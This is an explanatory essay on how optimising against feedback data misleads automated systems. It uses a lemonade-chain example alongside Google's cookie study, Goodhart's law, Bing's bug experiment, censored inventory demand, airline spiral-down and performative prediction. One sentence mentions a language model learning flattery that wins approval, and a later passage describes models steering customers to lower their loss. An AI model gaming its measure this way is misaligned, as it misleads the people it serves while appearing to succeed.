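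It is hard to tell from the results which recipe was best. The best-rated batch in Pittsburgh had 108 g of sugar to 167 g of flour. The recipe that the model predicted would be best had 262 g of sugar, more than twice as much, but was otherwise nearly the same. The 108 g batch was the highest-rated of 90, so its score may have been luck. Or the model may have smoothed over a real preference for less sugar, since it predicts similar scores for similar recipes. A direct taste comparison could have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

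In California, the predicted best recipe had 90 g of sugar, the lowest amount the search allowed. A prediction at the edge of the range may mean that the limit stopped the search before it found a peak. Some of the limits came from chefs' edits to the recipes, and the one for baking soda came from a spreadsheet error.

The predicted best California recipe also had practically no cayenne pepper, while both of the top Pittsburgh recipes had a quarter of a teaspoon. Californians may like milder cookies, but the baking process, the rating scale and the setting all changed along with the tasters, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is *V* and how much is *B*. Kochanski and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that cayenne divided their tasters, and that optimising the overall average was a limitation of their design.

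The paper's main evidence that the cookies improved is that the predicted best recipe in each study scored between 0.9 and 2.9 standard deviations above a random recipe. However, the same model picked the winner and produced those scores, so they may be inflated by the optimizer's curse. The wins over the control cookie are statistically less impressive, but they come from people who ate the cookies rather than from the model's predictions.

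### Goodhart's law

Chance and bias exist before anyone optimises. Goodhart's law describes how optimising can also break the connection between a measure and the aim. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the more popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants, which can occur together.

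The effect in the ten identical batches is called *regressional* Goodhart. If the measure is the aim plus random noise, selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian methods such as shrinkage can deal with it. Both claims are right, because shrinkage corrects the estimate on average but can't identify which of the ten batches was lucky.

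*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the rating rises from 6.8 at 60 g of sugar to 6.95 at 65 g. A straight line through those points predicts 7.7 at 90 g. But if each extra gram helps less than the one before, the rating might peak at 70 g and fall to 6.2 by 90 g. The line was a good approximation where the chain had data, but optimising it led the chain to sugar levels it had never tested. In other cases the relationship changes abruptly. Customers may prefer colder lemonade at every temperature the chain has tried, but if the chain keeps lowering the temperature, the lemonade will freeze in the dispenser. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant of Goodhart as especially worrying because it often comes with little or no warning.

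*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the aim. Suppose the chain finds that kiosks with long queues get high ratings, because hot weather both brings more customers and makes them enjoy the lemonade more. If the system then cuts staff to lengthen the queues, it will make customers angry. A simpler case is a rating screen with 8 already selected, which will probably raise average ratings without improving the lemonade.

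*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goal. Kiosk managers who get a bonus for high ratings can ask only smiling customers to fill in the form. A rival or supplier can do more damage by paying for reviews. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes the standard example, a bounty on rats in French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for rat tails, so the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

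Knowing which variant of Goodhart's law is involved helps in choosing a remedy. Shrinkage helps with the regressional variant, and limits on the recipe help with the extremal one. Neither would stop a manager from choosing who gets the feedback form, or a language model from learning flattery that wins people's approval.

Heavy optimisation can do more damage when the gap between measure and aim can get very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap's distribution, and that long tails, where very large gaps are rare but not negligible, favour the harmful result. For the chain, such a gap could come from an ingredient that tastes wonderful and makes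 people ill overnight. A system that tries ten recipes will probably never find that ingredient, but one that tries ten thousand may well find it, and the recipe containing it will get the highest rating.

### The Bing bug

Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Two of the top goals of Bing's executives were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. With the bug, searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

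Users who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere. The lasting effects of showing people more ads also take time to appear. No one at Bing wanted to keep the bug, but a self-adjusting system built to maximize revenue per user would have kept it and tried similar changes.

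This is closest to causal Goodhart. A good search engine attracts more searches, so the number of searches is usually some indication of quality, but the bug raised that number without improving the search engine.

To find a better objective, the team split the number of searches per month into three factors:

users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of use that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can't measure an effect on the number of users, because the experimenter decides how many go into each group. Searches per session should generally go down, since people want to finish quickly, but a drop can also mean that they gave up. Sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back. The team made sessions per user a key part of Bing's objective and recommended against using searches or revenue per user on their own.

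The split shows how a total can rise even as people visit less often. If users made 5% fewer visits but needed 16% more searches per visit, total searches would still rise by 10%. (These figures are invented; the paper doesn't report sessions during the bug.) The lemonade chain could misread its sales in the same way. Saltier lemonade leaves people thirsty, so more of them buy a second bottle on the spot, and sales go up even if fewer return the next day. The chain would do better to count return visits.

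Sessions per user is a better measure than searches, but a search engine could still raise it by answering only half of each question. People might return later in the day for the other half, and each return would count as a new session. Kohavi and colleagues seem aware of this weakness, since they say they would count completed tasks per user if they had a good way to identify tasks. They also assume that a better experience brings in more users over time, which they can't test in an experiment.

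### Would more data fix it?

An engineer might reply that these problems all come from small samples. Forty ratings is very few, and a company with millions of customers can make *e* as small as it likes.

Collecting more ratings removes most of the error due to chance. With 4,000 ratings per batch instead of 40, the standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.03, and the best of ten identical batches typically scores only 0.05 points above average. A recipe that was really 0.1 points worse than another would get the higher average rating about 1% of the time instead of 41%.

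But the extra ratings have to be independent, and everyone who rates a batch on a hot afternoon shares the same weather. If weather alone typically moves a batch's average up or down by 0.3 points, even a million ratings from that afternoon would leave a typical error of 0.3. The chain would need ratings from more afternoons, or a control drink like Google's control cookie. Microsoft also found that, for several of its key measures, running an experiment longer did not make the estimated effect more precise.

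More data does not reduce bias, and it can make the resulting mistakes more certain. With 40 ratings each, the chilli lemonade beats the plain one about 79% of the time, although customers like it less. With 400 ratings each, it wins more than 99% of the time, because the larger sample removes most of the noise that sometimes led the chain to the right choice. Shrinkage no longer helps either, since the shrinkage factor is close to 1 for a large sample.

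Collecting more and better data can reduce some kinds of bias, but it doesn't correct a measure that misses the aim. The company could assign recipes to kiosks at random or follow up with customers who didn't answer, and a high response rate would have exposed the problem with the chilli lemonade. But Bing's test was already a controlled experiment with randomly assigned users, and it accurately measured a real increase in revenue, which wasn't the aim.

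Google's bakers also decided against pursuing more precision while they were still in Pittsburgh. They felt they were getting close to the best recipe for the ingredients they had, and could have used their remaining kitchen sessions to refine it further. They added orange extract to the search instead, partly because the ideal amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were.

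## Sales data shaped by the seller's own stock and prices

A kiosk that stocks 60 bottles of lemonade cannot record a 61st sale, however long the queue is. Unlike ratings, sales data includes every buyer without anyone having to fill in a form, but it only shows what customers did with the stock and prices in front of them. If a system treats sales as a measure of what customers wanted, its own past choices can make a bad stock level or price look correct.

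### Censored demand

Suppose the lemonade costs $5 and the number of people who want a bottle each day is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140, so average demand is 100. The system sets each period's daily stock to the previous period's average daily sales, and each period is long enough for daily variation to average out. The system starts with 100 bottles a day. When demand is 60 or 80, the chain sells that many, but in the other three cases it sells 100 and runs out. Average sales are (60 + 80 + 100 + 100 + 100)/5 = 88, so the system cuts the stock to 88.

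| Period | Daily stock | Average recorded sales | Average customers turned away per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 2 | 88 | 80.8 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 29.5 |

The stock falls every period even though demand never changes. Once it is below 80 bottles, it falls each period by a fifth of the remaining distance to 60. At 60, the chain would sell every bottle every day and its forecasts would match its sales exactly, but it would turn away an average of 40 customers a day. Researchers call demand that goes unrecorded because a product sold out *censored demand*.

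Average demand is also the wrong target. Inventory researchers call this decision the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who must choose each morning's stock before knowing the day's demand. If a bottle costs $1.25 to make and doesn't keep overnight, each missed sale loses $3.75 of profit and each leftover bottle loses $1.25. An extra bottle is worth stocking if its chance of selling, times $3.75, exceeds its chance of not selling, times $1.25. So the best stock is the smallest one that covers demand on at least 3.75/(3.75 + 1.25) = 75% of days. Here that is 120 bottles, which earn an average profit of $330 a day, compared with $225 for a stock of 60.

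This better target does not solve the problem if the system still learns from sales. The system would then stock the 75th percentile of recorded sales, which cannot exceed the current stock because no day's sales can, so the stock can fall but never rise. If the system starts at 100 bottles and updates every week, there is about a 2% chance each week that demand is 80 or less on at least six of the seven days. That would permanently lower the stock to 80 or below. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 63%.

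Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily restocking in which a forecast set the stock level and was then updated from the resulting sales. When the forecasting model treated sales as demand, the stock level deteriorated steadily after a stock-out. They call this unrealistic because any inventory manager would notice and correct the forecast. That is probably true of a shop where someone approves the orders, but it is less reassuring when the system was installed to replace that person.

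### Finding the missing demand

The easiest correction is to record whether the kiosk sold out, and ideally when. The system still needs a way to use the sold-out days, because dropping them makes the demand estimate worse. At a stock of 100, only the days with a demand of 60 or 80 would be left, and the average would fall from 88 to 70. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) tested this shortcut along with other simple ones and found that it performed remarkably poorly.

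A better method is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts a sold-out day as a day when demand was at least as high as the stock. Suppose the chain stocks 110 bottles. Demand goes above 60 on four-fifths of days, above 80 on three-quarters of those days, and above 100 on two-thirds of the days when it goes above 80. Demand is therefore above 100 on 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/5 of days. Each fraction can come from different days, so a day with low stock still helps to estimate the fractions for lower levels of demand.

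However, the estimate only goes up to the highest stock the chain has tried. If the two busiest kinds of day brought 200 and 300 customers instead of 120 and 140, the records at a stock of 110 would be identical, but the best stock would be 200. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* shows that when the best stock is higher than any in the records, the loss may not shrink at all, however many days are recorded.

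One way round this is to make an assumption about the demand that went unrecorded. A *Tobit model* assumes that demand scatters around its forecast in a bell curve, and estimates the hidden part of the curve from the visible part. In Pedregal and Trapero's simulation, this stopped the stock from spiralling down, and the forecasts were equally accurate whether stock-outs were common or rare. Using hourly sales improved the forecasts further. If a kiosk usually makes three-quarters of its sales by four o'clock and sells its 90th and last bottle at four, demand that day was probably about 120. But both methods depend on assumptions that could have been tested with the missing data. For example, if a school trip emptied the kiosk at noon, the hourly method would greatly overestimate demand for the afternoon.

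Demand also varies with things the chain can see, such as the weather. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and Arts, 2026) presents a method that estimates the best order directly from such information and past stock levels, without first estimating demand. The paper reports better results on real retail data, and the method can handle hundreds of thousands of records.

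The other way is to stock more than seems necessary on a few days and see how much sells. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how much this reduces the worst-case regret of a system that uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, meaning its regret under the pattern of demand that would hurt it most. In their example with 50 days of records, replacing one ordinary day with a day of ample stock cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. Without such days, the system stopped improving after a few tens of observations. With five of them, a new policy they designed came within 5.3% of the best result possible had demand been fully visible on all 50 days. These are worst cases, so a typical shop would probably gain less.

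The lemonade chain loses little by stocking extra bottles to see how many it could sell. Stocking 140 bottles instead of 120 reduces the average daily profit from $330 to $325, so five days of it cost $25. If a bottle cost $4 to make, stocking 140 would lose $60 a day on average, while the best stock would earn $60. But the best stock would then only need to cover demand on 20% of days, so the chain would have little use for knowing how busy its busiest days are. Kumar and Mouchtaki also mention costs not counted here, such as friction with suppliers and extra shelf space. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, give a rule that deliberately orders slightly too much, and prove that its regret is close to the lowest achievable.

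*On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) concluded that censoring costs a seller a negligible amount when the decision is repeated many times, which seems to contradict all this. The policy behind that result picks its stock level at random, favouring levels that have done well, and uses a cost estimate designed for censored records. It therefore never stops trying high stock levels, and censoring costs it much less than it costs a system that treats sales as demand.

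### The spiral-down effect

Airlines found a version of the problem that remains even when they count every customer. An airline sells similar seats at high and low fares, and people who book early tend to want the low one. It therefore reserves some seats for customers who will pay more, and the number reserved is called the *protection level*.

*Littlewood's rule*, from 1972, sets that number. Selling one more seat at the low fare brings in *f*₂ for certain. Holding it back brings in the high fare, *f*₁, but only if enough high-fare customers turn up. So the airline should keep protecting seats until the chance of selling the next one at the high fare drops to *f*₂/*f*₁. With fares of 400 and 100, it should protect enough seats to meet high-fare demand on 75% of flights. This is the newsvendor calculation again, and the lemonade chain also got 75% because its costs happened to have the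 same ratio.

The rule works if low-fare customers book first and everyone wants only one kind of ticket. But some people will pay the high fare if they have to and take the low one if they can. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline ignores these customers and keeps updating its forecasts. Opening more low-fare seats lets more of them buy at the low fare. The airline then records fewer high-fare sales, concludes that high-fare demand has dropped, and protects fewer seats for it, which opens even more seats at the low fare.

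*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a master's thesis that restates the paper's main results, works through a simple case. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly each time. All of them would pay 400, but they buy at 100 if they can. The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats for the high fare, which is the best it can do. It then sets each new protection level at the 75th percentile of all the high-fare sales it has recorded.

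| Flights | Seats protected | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| From 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The airline protected 60 seats and sold only 50 of them, so it makes its first cut by releasing ten. Those ten go to people who would have paid four times as much. By flight 257, revenue has fallen by 75%, although customers are as willing to pay as they were at the start. The decline slows because the airline keeps all its old records, so each new low figure has less effect. If it had used only data from the latest flight, it would have been selling every ticket at the low fare by the sixth flight.

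Every customer in this example gets a ticket, so recording sell-outs or estimating hidden demand would change nothing. High-fare demand depends on how many cheap seats are open, but the airline treats it as fixed. A kiosk that sold yesterday's lemonade at half price next to today's could make the same mistake. The more cheap bottles it put out, the fewer full-price bottles it would sell, and the weaker full-price demand would look.

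The outcome depends on the assumptions. According to Eijken, if every customer is flexible and there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero after a finite number of flights. If there are exactly as many customers as seats, the protection level stays where it started. If there are more customers than seats, it rises until everybody pays the high fare. Eijken also considers random demand, where average high-fare sales equal the current protection level. In that case, protection spirals down when the low fare is more than half the high fare if the airline models those sales with a normal distribution, or more than 37% of it if the airline uses an exponential distribution. Eijken considers both ratios realistic.

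This can happen even with forecasting methods like those in the proofs, which would settle on the right answer if the distribution of the data settled down. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference summary of the work, give an example in which learning from data is worse than not learning at all. A flight has 100 seats, the low fare is 70% of the high one, and some customers are flexible while others are not. The best protection level is 95 seats. Without updating, the airline's incorrect model would protect 70, which is too few but tolerable. When the airline instead starts at 100 and updates after each flight, protection falls to the worst possible level over about 2,000 simulated flights.

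These proofs and simulations concern a stylised flight and do not show how much money any airline has lost. Kleywegt and colleagues say only that some practitioners know of the effect. But the behaviour that drives it seems common. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang report in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that in airline booking data an unexpectedly large fraction of customers often choose the cheapest fare available.

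Better estimation helps only if it accounts for switching. *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (2010) presents a method that provably avoids spiralling down when sales records are censored. The proof shows that the forecast converges to the true distribution of demand, but high-fare demand has no single true distribution when customers are flexible. Eijken simulated a version of the standard airline method that allows for switching and found that it reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. He adds that avoiding a spiral shouldn't be the goal, since a method can hold protection steady and still earn little.

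### A price that confirms itself

A system can settle on the wrong price even without stock-outs or cheap alternatives. The lemonade chain's true demand is still 200 − 20*p* bottles a day, so the best price is $5, which brings in $500 a day. Suppose the system instead estimates demand as 120 − 8.57*p*. The best price under that estimate is $7, with predicted sales of 60 bottles a day. True demand at $7 is also 60. The system therefore charges $7 and takes in $420 a day, and its error goes undetected because sales at that price match the prediction.

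Two weeks of unusual weather could be enough to create this belief. Suppose the chain first charged $6 for a week and then $8 for a week. True demand at those prices is 80 and 40 bottles a day, but cold weather cut sales by about 11 bottles a day in the first week, and hot weather raised them by about 11 in the second. A straight line through the results is almost exactly 120 − 8.57*p*. Later sales of 60 bottles a day at $7 don't change the line's slope, because $7 is halfway between the two prices and 60 is halfway between the two sales figures.

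For every price between $0 and $10, there is a belief about demand that makes that price look best and that sales at that price will confirm. A system that believes demand is 280 − 46.7*p will charge $3, expect 140 sales, get them, and take in $420, the same as at $7. The owner's written limit of $5.50 would have prevented most of the chain's loss from charging $7, since revenue at $5.50 is $495. It would not have prevented the loss at $3, which is within the permitted range.

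Researchers call this failure *incomplete learning*, and J. Michael Harrison, Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi have analysed it in pricing. It affects *greedy* systems, which always charge the price that currently looks best. In practice, sales at $7 would vary from day to day, shifting the estimated line a little and the price with it. But these accidental price changes may be too small to correct the line's slope.

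### Forcing the price to vary

The remedy is to change the price on purpose. The chain's daily revenue is 500 − 20(*p* − 5)², so the cost of an experiment is easy to calculate. Suppose the system is stuck at $7 and alternates between two prices, one above $7 and one below, until the sales data distinguish the true slope from its estimate. Daily sales have a standard deviation of about 28 bottles, as in the stock example, and the experiment ends when the gap between the two slopes' predictions is twice the standard error.

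| Prices tested | Extra cost per day | Days needed | Total extra cost | Lost meanwhile by being near $7 instead of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 and $7.25 | $1.25 | 392 | about $490 | about $31,000 |
| $6 and $8 | $20 | about 25 | about $490 | about $2,000 |

Moving the price four times as far costs sixteen times as much a day but gives the answer in a sixteenth of the time, so the two experiments' price changes cost the same in total. The cautious experiment is still much worse overall, because the chain keeps charging roughly the wrong price for over a year while it runs.

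Once the price is nearly right there is less to gain, so the tests should get smaller. A common schedule divides the size of the first test by the fourth root of the number of days. If the chain starts by moving the price $1 away from the apparent best, it moves it 50 cents on day 16 and 10 cents on day 10,000. Around the true best price, these tests cost about $370 over the first 100 days and about $4,000 over the first 10,000. The total grows with the square root of time, so the cost per day falls.

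*Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) proves that no pricing policy can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of periods, √*T*, so a seller must lose some revenue while learning. The paper credits Keskin and Zeevi with an earlier proof for straight-line demand.

Several methods come near that limit. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart's method controls the variance of past prices so that they stay varied enough to learn from. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, place its regret at or near the minimum growth rate. Keskin and Zeevi's method requires each price to be far enough from the average of past prices, yet close enough to the one that currently looks best. Nambiar and colleagues give its maximum regret as growing like √*T* log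 *T*, slightly faster than the minimum. These growth rates do not show how many dollars a given method would cost an owner.

### When a wrong demand model is good enough

So far, demand has followed a straight line that the system had to find, but real demand curves bend. Besbes and Zeevi found that, under fairly general conditions, a seller who fits a straight line anyway loses almost nothing. Under their policy, the seller charges the price that currently looks best, then a slightly different price for the same length of time. The seller then fits a line to only the sales from those two periods, moves to the best price under that line, and repeats the process.

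Suppose lemonade sales actually fall by about 18% with each extra dollar. Demand is then a curve, and the best price is still $5. If the chain starts at $3 and measures the slope accurately, the line that fits the curve around $3 has its best price at $4. The line around $4 has its best price at $4.50, and the next one at $4.75. These lines are all badly wrong at $9, but each only needs the right height and slope near the current price. So when a line's best price is the current price, that price is also a peak of the true revenue curve.

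Each round halves the distance to $5 in this example. In general, the distance shrinks by a factor of up to

½ × |λ″| × λ / (λ′)²

where λ is true demand at a given price, λ′ is its slope and λ″ is how fast the slope changes. Besbes and Zeevi require this to be less than 1 at every permitted price. It is 0 for a straight line and ½ for the lemonade curve, but it can exceed 1 where demand bends sharply. The price tests must also shrink over time, while each test must last longer, so that the system can still measure the slope through the noise. Then the price converges to the true best one, and with a suitable schedule regret grows only slightly faster than √*T*.

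The policy was also simulated on 500 random demand curves of each type. After 1,000 periods, it had earned between 80% and 97% of the best possible revenue when demand was curved, and between 87% and 95% when demand was a straight line. The 80% result occurred when sales were noisy and the price tests were smallest.

The result depends on the system learning both the height and the slope of the line. Suppose the lemonade system is set up to assume that 160 people a day would take a free bottle, when the true number is 200, and it learns only the slope. It will settle at the price where true sales are half of 160, which is $6, and take $480 a day. With a figure of 120, the price where it could settle would be $7, but the slightest disturbance would push the price away from $7 in growing swings. If the permitted range were $5 to $9, the price would end up alternating between $9 and $5.40. Besbes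 and Zeevi point out that a seller in this position might wrongly conclude that demand was changing. The sales at $9 and $5.40 would be enough to work out the true line, but the system cannot use them this way because it cannot revise the 120.

Nambiar and colleagues found a more serious failure in systems that also take account of changing circumstances. Suppose the chain records each day as cool, warm or hot. True demand at price *p* is 200 − 20*p* on cool and warm days and 260 − 20*p* on hot ones. An experienced manager has been setting the best price, $5 on cool and warm days and $6.50 on hot ones, so the records show sales of 100, 100 and 130. The system fits a model that is linear in both price and weather, so at any given price, going from warm to hot must add as many sales as going from cool to warm. In the only such model that fits these records, the weather has no effect and every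 extra dollar on the price *adds* 20 sales.

The model cannot represent how hot days affect sales. Prices were high on exactly those days, so the model attributes their effect on sales to the higher prices, and the sales history contains nothing that would reveal the error.

Their solution is to move the price up or down by a small random amount, as if by tossing a coin each day. Because the coin toss is unrelated to the weather, the system can estimate the effect of price by comparing sales on "up" days with sales on "down" days. If the toss moves the price by 25 cents each way, the two prices differ by 50 cents, and sales are 10 bottles lower on "up" days in all three kinds of weather. This gives the correct slope of −20 bottles per dollar. The system then estimates the effect of the weather separately.

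Adding random changes to prices helps only if the system estimates the effect of price from those changes alone. In the simulations, one rival algorithm also added random amounts to its prices but then fitted price and weather together in the usual way. Its estimates moved away from the correct values and stuck at the edge of the permitted range.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they allow the model to be wrong about different things. In Besbes and Zeevi's setting, demand may curve with price, but the curve doesn't change over time. The chain can therefore test two prices under the same conditions, and its straight-line model needs to be accurate only near one price. In Nambiar and colleagues' setting, demand is a straight line in price but also depends on circumstances in a way the model gets wrong. These keep changing, so the chain can never test two prices under the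 same conditions, and the model has to work on cool and hot days alike. Both papers assume that no rivals respond to the seller and that customers' tastes stay the same.

Besbes and Zeevi compare their policy with the best price under true demand, while Nambiar and colleagues compare theirs with the best linear model. Nambiar and colleagues also show that the gap between that model and true demand can cost the same amount every day forever. With random price changes, the lemonade chain would find the right slope and the best straight-line treatment of the weather, but it would still charge somewhat wrong prices until somebody gave it a better model of hot days.

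In simulations based on three years of transactions from a department store chain, supplied by Oracle Retail, their method earned 8–20% more revenue on average than algorithms that ignored the problem. The team simulated sales using a demand model built from the data and did not change prices in stores, so the size of the gain depends on how well the model matches real shoppers. In a separate simulation with invented data, the method had lower regret than all three alternatives only after about 1,000 periods, or nearly three years for a kiosk that changes its price once a day.

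## Products that change their customers

In the stock and price examples, the lemonade chain misread customers whose preferences stayed the same. But customers can also get used to what they are sold. If a few seasons of sweet lemonade make people want it sweeter, a system that accurately measures and follows their taste can still end up far from the launch recipe.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model learns from data that the previous model helped create.

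### A recipe that follows taste

Suppose the chain asks its customers after each season how much sugar they want, and uses the average answer the next season. The result depends on how their taste responds to the *s* grams per litre they have been drinking.

| Average taste after a season | Recipe in successive seasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 0.5*s* | 60, 70, 75, 77.5 | Approaches 80 g |
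| 5 + *s* | 60, 65, 70, 75 | Rises 5 g a season without end |
| 130 − *s* | 60, 70, 60, 70 | Alternates forever |

With the first rule, customers who drink 80 g lemonade want exactly 80 g, so the recipe stops changing there. With the second, they always want 5 g more than they have, so no recipe will satisfy them. With the third, customers tire of sweetness and miss it when it's reduced. A recipe of 65 g would suit them, but the chain keeps adjusting the recipe past it.

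Perdomo and colleagues study this procedure in general form, as *repeated risk minimization*, or retraining:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) on data *z* from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ* is the model (for the chain, the sugar level) and *z* is one customer's data (the level that customer wants). The loss *ℓ* measures how badly the two match, and *D*(*θ*ₜ) is the data that appears when the chain uses model *θ*ₜ. A *stable point* is a model with the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, so retraining does not change it. An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it would produce.

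The main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

*Sensitivity*, *ε*, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. *Strong convexity*, *γ*, is the minimum sharpness with which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When the curve is sharp, a small shift in the data moves the best model only a little. *Smoothness*, *β*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes.

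If the chain's loss is the squared gap (*z* − *s*)², its slope is 2(*s* − *z*), which changes by 2 for each gram of change in either the recipe or the taste. Both *γ* and *β* are therefore 2, and their ratio is 1. The first rule's sensitivity of 0.5 is below this ratio, so the recipe converges, and its distance from 80 g shrinks each season by the factor *εβ*/*γ* = 0.5. The other two rules have a sensitivity of 1, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

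Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can fail to settle even when the data barely changes in response to the model. A straight-line loss, for example, is lowest at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny shift in the data can move the lowest point to the other end. With limited data, the theorem guarantees only that the model will probably get close to the stable point and stay near it. That version requires *ε* to be less than half of *γ*/*β*, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of things recorded about each customer.

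The theory also assumes that using the same model again always produces the same data, whatever models came before, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. For the chain, this would mean that a season at 60 g has the same effect on people who have been drinking 80 g lemonade for ten years as on people who have never tried it. Real tastes probably adjust more slowly.

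If the response follows a fixed straight line, the owner can predict where the recipe will settle after only two updates, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows. The recipe rose from 60 g to 70 g and then to 75 g, so each change is 0.5 times the one before. The part of taste that the recipe doesn't influence is 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 40 g, which puts the stable point at 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80 g. If survey error had made the third recipe 76 g instead of 75 g, the predicted stable point would have been 85 g.

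### Stable, but not best

Suppose every customer wants 70 g after the first season at 60 g. Half will always want 70 g, while the others get used to whatever they drink and always want 10 g more. When the recipe uses *s* grams, the average taste is (70 + *s* + 10)/2 = 40 + 0.5*s*, so the recipe again goes to 80 g.

At 80 g, half the customers want 70 g and half want 90 g, so everyone is 10 g away from what they want, as they were at launch. A 70 g recipe would have suited the first half perfectly and left the others no worse off, so it is the best recipe. It is also the sweetest that the owner's written limits allow. But the system would not stay there, because customers surveyed at 70 g would ask for 75 g on average.

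Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point and an optimal point are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The two points must therefore be close when customers barely respond. In the lemonade example, with recipes restricted to between 60 and 80 g, *L* is 60 and the bound is 30 g, which is wider than the entire 20 g range.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never gives a reason to change it. The chain's self-confirming price of $7 was similar. The data can confirm that a recipe is stable, but it generally can't show how customers would respond to a different recipe after drinking it for a season.

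An optimal point can also be undesirable, because it is optimal only for the loss. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be adapted to an app that predicts whether a certain type of customer will choose the sweeter of two lemonades. Suppose the true chance is 60% plus a fifth of the app's prediction, because a higher prediction gives the sweet drink a better place on the screen. A prediction of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance 75%. But the average squared error is lowest if the app predicts 83%, when the true chance is only 77%. The exaggeration reduces the error by making customers' choices more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

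A system can therefore lower its loss either by fitting its predictions to customers as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing customers so that they are easier to predict, which they call *steering*. A falling loss doesn't show which has happened.

### Whether quality wins in the end

Hardt's paper gives a reason for optimism. Suppose an app lists drinks in order of predicted sales, and a drink's actual daily sales are 0.1 times its underlying appeal plus 0.9 times the prediction. Plain lemonade has an appeal of 100 and mint 50, but the app starts with the wrong predictions, 40 for plain and 80 for mint. After one round of retraining on actual sales, the predictions are 46 and 77. After six rounds they are about 68 and 66, so the order matches the drinks' appeal even though the predictions have nine times as much weight in the sales formula. With more retraining,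 they approach 100 and 50.

Hardt calls the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence the *stable signal*. In his basic model, retraining finds the direction of this signal however strong the feedback is, but once the feedback coefficient reaches 1, the system won't settle without a correction. One remedy is to add a penalty of *δ* times the squared prediction to the loss. In the runaway recipe, where taste was 5 + *s*, the penalty makes each new recipe (5 + *s*)/(1 + *δ*). The recipe then settles at 5/*δ* grams, which is 50 g if *δ* is 0.1 and 100 g if it is 0.05.

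So the penalty stops the runaway, but whoever sets *δ* also sets the sugar level. Hardt says that the ranking of alternatives survives, but not their absolute values. That is good enough for an app that ranks drinks, but of little use for deciding how much sugar to put in one.

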